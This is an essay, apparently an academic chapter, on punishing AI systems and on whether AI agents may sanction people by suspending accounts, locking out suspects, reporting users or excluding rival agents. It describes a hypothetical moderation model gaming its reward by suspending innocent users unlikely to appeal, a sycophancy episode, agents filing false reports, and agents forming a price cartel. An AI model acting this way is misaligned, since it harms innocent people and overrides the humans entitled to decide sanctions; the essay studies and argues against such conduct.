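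A more basic objection is that something without feelings cannot bear a burden. Abbott and Sarch reply that Hart's definition of punishment requires only consequences that people normally consider unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik's sentence was a punishment even though he wanted to go to prison. But Breivik lost his freedom whether he minded or not, and it is unclear what a program loses when someone switches it off. Abbott and Sarch also suggest that an AI might have interests without feelings, as a plant does. But it would be odd to say that a gardener punished a tree by not watering it, and Feinberg denied that plants have interests in the sense that matters, because they have no beliefs or wishes.

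Abbott and Sarch's best reply is that a court could convict an AI without punishing it. This resembles the suggestion that a court might publicly condemn a violent husband without imposing hard treatment. Convicting an AI in this way would work only if the public accepted that a program can be guilty, and they concede that convicting programs might dilute the meaning of a conviction.

In the end they oppose punishing AI, because it could confuse people about what AI systems are, harm innocent owners and lead to demands for AI rights. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits, so punishing AI fails the necessity test. They assume that AI systems are not conscious, and say matters would be different if the systems could suffer.

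In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley is more favourable. He discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argued that using such weapons would be unjust because possibly nobody would deserve punishment for the attack. The programmers may have taken all reasonable care, the commander did not order it, and the machine cannot suffer.

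Cogley answers that a robot fit for such work would have to respond to moral criticism. He uses "machine guilt" for whatever internal state makes a robot change its future choices when people blame it, even if the robot feels nothing. He concedes that harmless treatment may not strictly be punishment, so he calls it "punishment*", which would include disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. If people have to suffer to learn from punishment, he thinks it is an advantage that robots could learn without suffering. He also thinks that people who want punishment to hurt because they enjoy hurting wrongdoers should give up that wish.

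This omits Moore's view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not anyone enjoys it. On that view, a robot that cannot suffer cannot get what it deserves. Cogley's purposive argument also supports destroying a robot less well than correcting it, because a destroyed robot learns nothing. And if engineers could correct the robot just as well without blaming it, the condemnation would have to serve someone else, perhaps the dead soldiers' families.

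Many people want to punish machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) reports a survey of 3,315 Americans, repeated with another 244. Participants read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the person. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, with an average rating of 0.54.

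The participants doubted that the punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful about reform (0.55), but those who expected it did not want more punishment than the others did. The participants rated whether punishment would deter the machine, so their doubts do not refute Abbott and Sarch, who hoped that punishing an AI might deter people from developing harmful systems.

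Victims might still feel better if a court punished the machine that hurt them. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the public wants and what the law can provide. In an experiment they describe, people gave up money to reduce the reward of a computer program that had treated them unfairly, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. If a machine feels no pain, Bentham's objection to punishing merely for other people's satisfaction no longer applies, and an inexpensive ceremony in which officials delete a program might pass his test.

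Punishing an AI system, even as a ceremony, could do harm by drawing blame away from the people responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, the airline tried to deny responsibility for it. A tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers, just as it was for the rest of its website. If the law could punish the chatbot instead, companies would have a reason to blame their chatbots.

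## Whether a trained goal can justify a sanction

An AI agent that reports a fraud without being asked, or locks out the person it suspects, may be choosing good means to a good end. Purposive reasoning would then seem to justify its action as it would an official's, even though the official's aims were adopted by a legislature and the agent's came from training.

### How a model gets its goals

Developers usually start with a behaviour specification, a published document that states how their models should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. During training, people or other models score a model's responses, partly by how well they fit the document, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result is a trained goal, an aim that the model actually pursues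 and that may differ from what the developer wrote.

The goal a model is trained on can differ from the purpose of the sanctions it imposes. Suppose a social network trains a model to suspend accounts that break its rules, and the model earns a point for every suspension that stands. Human reviewers check a suspension only if the user appeals. The model can score well by finding rule-breakers, but it can score higher by also suspending innocent people who are unlikely to appeal, perhaps because they can't read the language of the appeal form.

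*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition, it may accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. The last problem is the most worrying for sanctions, because a model could pass every test and still have the wrong goal.

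Ahmed and colleagues measured how closely 16 models followed such documents. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. The judges were three of the tested models, one from each company, so each also judged its own responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's document in 84 per cent of the tests, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in about three-quarters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64 per cent. The models probably failed less often in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included prompts likely to cause failures. Some failures were also trivial. Under OpenAI's document, refusals should be about one sentence long, so a polite but long refusal counted as a breach.

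Newer models have replaced all of these. OpenAI published its own tests in March 2026 and said they showed broad improvement, although a small part of this came from judging old models by new rules. It also said it writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so part of the gap between the two is deliberate. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026 and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

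### What developers tell models about enforcement

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses that build on its models, and from users. The autumn 2025 editions of its Model Spec also told models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, says the October 2026 revision left this chain of command essentially unchanged. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

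An earlier edition, which Ahmed and colleagues quote, gave models some responsibility for other people's safety. Models were to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when they identified a dangerous situation. A model could follow this instruction by telling a user to leave a room that smells of gas, which burdens nobody. The instruction is hard to read as permission to lock someone out of a bank account.

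Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is more open to reporting. It allows in principle that a model might rightly report severe human misconduct to an outside body without permission, after trying all other options. But Anthropic did not think Claude's judgement was good enough yet and worried about the harm mistakes could do, so it asked Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting for now. Claude may still object or decline to help.

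So when a model reports its user without being asked, its developer's document usually can't justify the report. Any justification has to come from the trained goal itself or from something outside both the goal and the document.

### The argument against extension

Walter, the householder who locked a burglar in his house for six months, chose a good end and effective means. Most people still think he had no right to do it. The same thought supports an argument against extending purposive justification to AI systems:

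1. Someone who imposes a sanction for a purpose must be entitled to pursue that purpose by coercion.
2. Legislation can give officials this entitlement.
3. Training cannot give it to a model.
4. So a model that reasons well about ends, means and costs from a trained goal does not thereby have a justification for sanctioning anyone.

The second premise is only that legislation can confer the entitlement. It does not always do so, since a majority can also pass a law against blasphemy. The third premise is plausible because training only explains why a model pursues an aim. Walter's upbringing may explain why he hates burglary, but it gave him no power over burglars. Training also lacks features that help make a legislated end acceptable, such as publication and the possibility of repeal. A developer cannot publish a goal it does not know its model has, and removing one may require retraining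 the model.

The behaviour specification is closer to legislation than the trained goal is. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution and says that publishing the rules means any change to them has to be explicit. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. This is better than writing the rules in secret, but OpenAI decided which objections to adopt, and someone whom a model locks out can't vote the company out of office. The Model Spec also sets rules for models, not for the people they deal with. A security firm may publish an excellent training manual and invite comments on it, but the manual gives its guards no authority over passers-by.

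OpenAI raises a related concern that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions at a very broad level.

Under this argument, a sanction can be justified even if whoever imposes it has impure motives. If a judge passes the lawful sentence on a burglar because she enjoys sending people to prison, the law may still justify the sentence, though her enjoyment does not. Similarly, a model with a strange trained goal could impose a sanction that is justified on other grounds. Its goal would still help predict what it will do when those grounds no longer apply.

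### Better results and the causes of goals

Instrumentalists such as Tadros and Yusari Khaliliyeh will reject the first premise, because they think an AI system that punished better than the police would have a claim to the authority to punish. If they are right, the argument against extension fails for any such system, and whether one exists is a matter of evidence. But the system's trained goal still would not justify its sanctions, because "better" has to mean better at achieving the aims that punishment ought to have. The social network's model may be very good at making suspensions stand, but that gives it no claim to authority.

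An instrumentalist also has to remember that a developer trains a policy, not a single act. Walter makes an exception only for himself, whereas a model that learns to make exceptions will make them wherever people use it. Suppose copies of a model lock out 1,000 people against instructions, each time because the copy is confident that it has found a fraud. In 900 cases the copy is right, which gains 5 units each, and in 100 it ruins an innocent person's business, which loses 60 units each. The net result is a loss of 1,500 units. The developer should therefore train the model to obey the instructions, even though most of the lockouts did some good.

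A second reply is that human goals also have causes that people did not choose. Genes and upbringing shape a legislator's aims as training shapes a model's, so it may seem arbitrary to let the legislator's aims justify a sanction but not the model's. On one version of this reply, everything humans and machines do is either determined or random, and neither humans nor machines can deserve blame. Treating someone as a responsible agent is then just a social practice, which people could extend to machines if the effects were good.

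This comparison answers the view that a model's goals do not count because they come from outside it. It does not count against the third premise, though, because nobody's goals give them authority simply by being their own. A legislator's dislike of burglary has no more legal force than Walter's until her colleagues vote for the bill. If people can decide to treat a machine as a responsible agent, they can presumably also decide to give it an office, and its authority would then come from their decision rather than its training.

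### Rules, defence and agreement

A more promising reply is that the AI, like Rawls's judge, may just be applying a rule that others enacted. If a parliament sets a fine for speeding and authorises cameras to issue it, the cameras need no entitlement of their own. They resemble Quinn's automatic devices, except that officials can switch them off and drivers can appeal.

The reply succeeds when someone with authority has given the AI the job. Knowing the rule is not enough, since Walter knew the sentence for burglary and copied it exactly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the common law of agency, in which an agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control. People cannot pass on a power they do not have, so a householder who could not lawfully imprison a burglar cannot authorise a robot to do it for him.

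The AI must also leave the choice of purposes to the people who made the rule, which is easier with a speed limit than with a ban on "abusive" messages. To apply the ban, the AI has to decide whether a joke between friends counts as abusive, and its trained goal will influence the answer. Human judges also bring their own values to vague rules, but they usually have to give reasons that a higher court can reject. An AI needs similar supervision, and more of it when the rule is vaguer.

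Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to eventually write and interpret laws as well as enforce them, which would challenge theories that base the law's legitimacy on its human origins. If models drafted the ban on abusive messages, interpreted it and suspended those who broke it, each step would weaken the claim that they were only applying someone else's rule. The claim might still hold if human legislators could understand the rule and were free to reject it.

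No one needs to hold an office to defend a victim. Anyone may pull Dean back out of Walter's window, so a security system may surely lock it. The victim's right to protection justifies the defence, so it does not matter where the defender's goal came from. But defence is justified only while the danger lasts, and any harm it does must be necessary and proportionate. Once Dean has run home, the danger is over, and an AI that then disabled his phone to teach him a lesson would need a different justification.

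Finally, private bodies sanction people who have agreed to their rules. A chess club that may suspend a cheat could presumably let an AI system detect the cheating, as long as its members had accepted this. But agreement covers only the people who gave it and the sanctions they accepted. An AI agent that reads its user's email will learn about clients, relatives and rivals who have made no such agreement.

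These last three replies do not refute the argument, but they limit what it rules out. An AI may sometimes impose a sanction because someone with authority told it to, because a victim needs protection, or because the person sanctioned agreed to it, but its trained goal does not entitle it to do so in any of these cases.

### What retribution and censure would require

For a positive retributivist, the wrongdoer's desert is already a reason to punish, so the AI does not need to pursue a good end. But it would have to recognise desert. It would need to distinguish a forged invoice from a careless one, and a bookkeeper who stole from one who acted under threat, often from documents alone. It is also unclear what motive it would need. If all that matters is that the guilty suffer, an accident could achieve this as well as a court. Most retributivists would say that a burglar who breaks his leg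 on the way home has had bad luck rather than punishment, because nobody broke it in response to the burglary. An AI that penalised him because such penalties scored well in training would be more like the accident than the court, unless it was also responding to the wrong itself.

Even a perfect judge of desert would still lack authority, like the fisherman who hangs Kant's last murderer.

Censure requires more, because on Duff's view, to condemn Dean is to call him to account on behalf of a community and to be ready to listen to his answer. An AI could deliver the condemnation, as a clerk reads out a verdict, provided that people with standing had reached the verdict or would stand behind it. To condemn him in its own right, it would need to understand why burglary is wrong, withdraw the condemnation if he had a good excuse, and be one of those he must answer to. A chatbot can already ask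 for an explanation and revise its judgement, but it is not a fellow citizen. An AI could more easily supply von Hirsch's second element, a self-interested reason not to offend, because a fine gives someone such a reason whoever or whatever imposes it.

### Suspending an account

Suppose a social network uses a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to suspend accounts under its published terms. The users accepted them, and the company decided to use the classifier, so the sanction rests on agreement and on a rule the classifier didn't make. But agreement is weak protection for someone whose customers are all on the network, so legislation has a role even here.

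The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 supplies some of the missing protections. Online platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning, for a reasonable period, and after considering the individual case. Whether a suspension is for illegal content or for breaking the platform's own terms, the platform must normally state its reasons, including the facts, the rule it relied on, and whether it used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and it may not decide their complaints by automation alone. Users can also go to an independent dispute body or to court. Small firms are exempt from some of these duties.

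The Act does not forbid an automated first decision, which seems right when a person can correct it. But the complaint procedure helps only those who complain. If a classifier wrongly suspends 1,000 people, 100 complain and reviewers reinstate 90 of them, 910 innocent people remain suspended. The invented model that learned to suspend people who never appeal would look excellent if judged by how many of its suspensions were overturned. To find mistakes among uncontested suspensions, the platform would have to check a random sample of them.

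A company can also leave the decision to people from the start. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that OpenAI offers to approved organisations. Its scores help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, and the organisations remain responsible for what they do next, including any duty to report. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) adds that OpenAI has introduced warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT to interrupt harmful behaviour. A short pause for this purpose is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because it ends by itself and does the user less harm if it is a mistake.

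### Locking out a suspected fraudster

Suppose a charity's bookkeeping agent notices on Friday night that Colin, the treasurer, is sending £40,000 to an account in his own name. He may be stealing it, or the charity may be repaying a loan the agent has no record of. The agent could hold the payment until the charity's chair reviews it on Monday. It could also lock Colin out of all the charity's systems for two weeks.

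Holding the payment does Colin 5 units of harm if he is honest and saves the charity from 1,000 units if he is stealing. Leaving aside any burden on a guilty treasurer, the hold is worthwhile if the chance that he is stealing is more than about 0.5 per cent. The lockout would do an honest Colin another 300 units of harm and, with the payment already on hold, would prevent only another 50 units of harm by a guilty one. It is worthwhile only if the agent can be at least 86 per cent sure of his guilt. An agent that compared the hold and lockout together with doing nothing would miss this, because the hold provides nearly all of the benefit.

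Defence of the charity therefore justifies holding the payment and telling the chair, even if the agent had no explicit instructions for such a case. It probably doesn't justify the lockout, which would also keep Colin from the records he needs to clear himself. The charity could authorise lockouts in advance, just as employers often suspend staff during an investigation, but it should then give Colin a quick way to reach a person who can reverse one.

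Under OpenAI's guidance on side effects, models should likewise keep their actions proportionate and avoid irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises. According to thezvi, the October 2026 revision lowered this guidance from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. That is reasonable when only the user is at risk, but it would be a poor rule if it let users override the guidance at the expense of someone like Colin.

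### Reporting a user

Now suppose Colin is the agent's own user and asks it to disguise the payment. The agent needs no special entitlement to refuse, since nobody has a right to be helped with a theft. It is harder to say whether the agent may also write to the police.

The argument against extension has less force here than it had against the lockout. Someone who reports a crime asks people with authority to consider a sanction rather than imposing one, and nobody needs to hold an office to do that. If a neighbour may report Colin, the origin of the agent's goals does not seem to disqualify it from doing the same.

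Other differences between the agent and the neighbour matter more. The agent knows about the payment because Colin let it read his files to work for him, so even if he is guilty, he can complain of betrayal. A person who knowingly makes a false accusation can be prosecuted, but it may be unclear who is responsible for an agent's false accusation. And the agent's decision may depend on a line in its instructions that has nothing to do with Colin. These objections are stronger for some recipients than for others. The charity's chair already has authority over the accounts, so telling her passes the matter to the right person. The police will normally investigate before anyone suffers a penalty, but a newspaper may not, so writing to a newspaper is the hardest to defend.

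A law or an employer could remove much of the difficulty by specifying in advance what an agent should report and to whom. Users would then know the terms on which they gave the agent access. The Digital Services Act already obliges companies that host other people's content to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. An agent that reports such crimes for its company under this duty is applying an enacted rule.

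Without such a rule, unauthorised reporting seems defensible only to prevent grave and imminent harm, when no one closer to the matter can act in time. Even that exception is risky, because a model that accepts it will sometimes mistake a novelist's notes for a real emergency. Anthropic's decision to rule out unauthorised reporting for now is a reasonable response to this risk, though it would become less reasonable as models' judgement improved.

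### Excluding another agent

When an online market excludes an agent, the agent's owner loses sales, even if the agent has no interests of its own. If the owners accepted the market's rules and the market checks accusations, removing an agent that cheats is much like suspending a member of a chess club. The experiment in which agents filed false reports to remove honest competitors shows why these checks are essential.

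The case is different if the agents make up the rule themselves. Suppose 50 agents sell the same lamp, and each has a trained goal of maximising its owner's profit. Forty-nine charge £20, and one charges £15. The 49 label it "disruptive" and refuse to let it list its lamps until it raises its price. Suppose the sanction works and nothing milder would have. It has a net benefit for the sellers, but it fails the net benefit test once the buyers are counted. A goal of maximising profit gives the buyers no weight, so better reasoning from that goal will never reveal the mistake. The agents have formed a cartel, and in most countries their owners could be in serious legal trouble.

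The example also shows why it isn't enough that each agent is free to choose its trading partners. If one agent refuses to deal with the cheap seller, the seller still has 48 others to trade with, but if they all refuse together, it is shut out of the market. A power that agents have only by acting together needs a rule that someone outside the group can enforce.

### Anchoring sanctions in law

Several recent proposals would tie AI agents, and the sanctions on them, to the legal system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent as a legal object that belongs to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal instrument, and the system would check the agent's actions against it as the agent acted. A clause could apply the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. A "legal kill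 switch" would allow an agent's authority to be revoked.

This would be a considerable improvement for the lamp sellers. The market could trace each agent to an owner, and its instrument could forbid agreements on price. If the market revoked an agent's authority, it would be applying a rule that a legislature or the owners had adopted. An owner who objected would have someone to complain to.

But the law's requirements are often impossible to check mechanically. A program can easily tell whether an agent has spent more than £500. To tell whether it has treated a customer "fairly", the system would need to interpret language, and if a model does that, its own trained goal influences the result. Revocation at machine speed would also come before any hearing. That is acceptable for a short suspension, like the hold on Colin's payment, but permanent exclusion should wait until the owner has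 had a chance to answer. If registration became a condition of taking part in the economy, the registrar would have enormous power, so who appoints and supervises it would matter as much as the technology. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance, its basis in legislation and empirical testing among the open questions, and participants outside the framework among its limits.

A registry that links agents to owners is little help when an agent has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They point out that maritime law faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were far away or hidden behind other companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody appears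 to defend it, sell it to pay the victims. Courts could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

One possible status for such agents is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which a society could hold an agent to its obligations without giving it a vote. This would be unfair to people, but not to an agent without interests. The proposal also gives the power to sanction to courts acting under law, so it avoids the argument against extension altogether. Seizing the agent's money to compensate a victim can be worthwhile even if it deters nothing, and by Hoskins's test it is not punishment, because it works whether or not the agent minds.

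Seizure does less to prevent further harm. A ship is in one harbour at a time, but an agent may have copies on servers in several countries, and seizing one copy leaves the rest running. Leibo and colleagues therefore stress that each agent needs a stable identity through which others can find it and hold it to its obligations. In his work on governing agents, Kolt doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so quickly and on such a scale, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

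When a company is responsible for AI agents, a state can often sanction the company without giving the agents any legal status. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The company can answer the allegation in court and change how it trains and tests its models, but penalizing the agents would not bring about either result.
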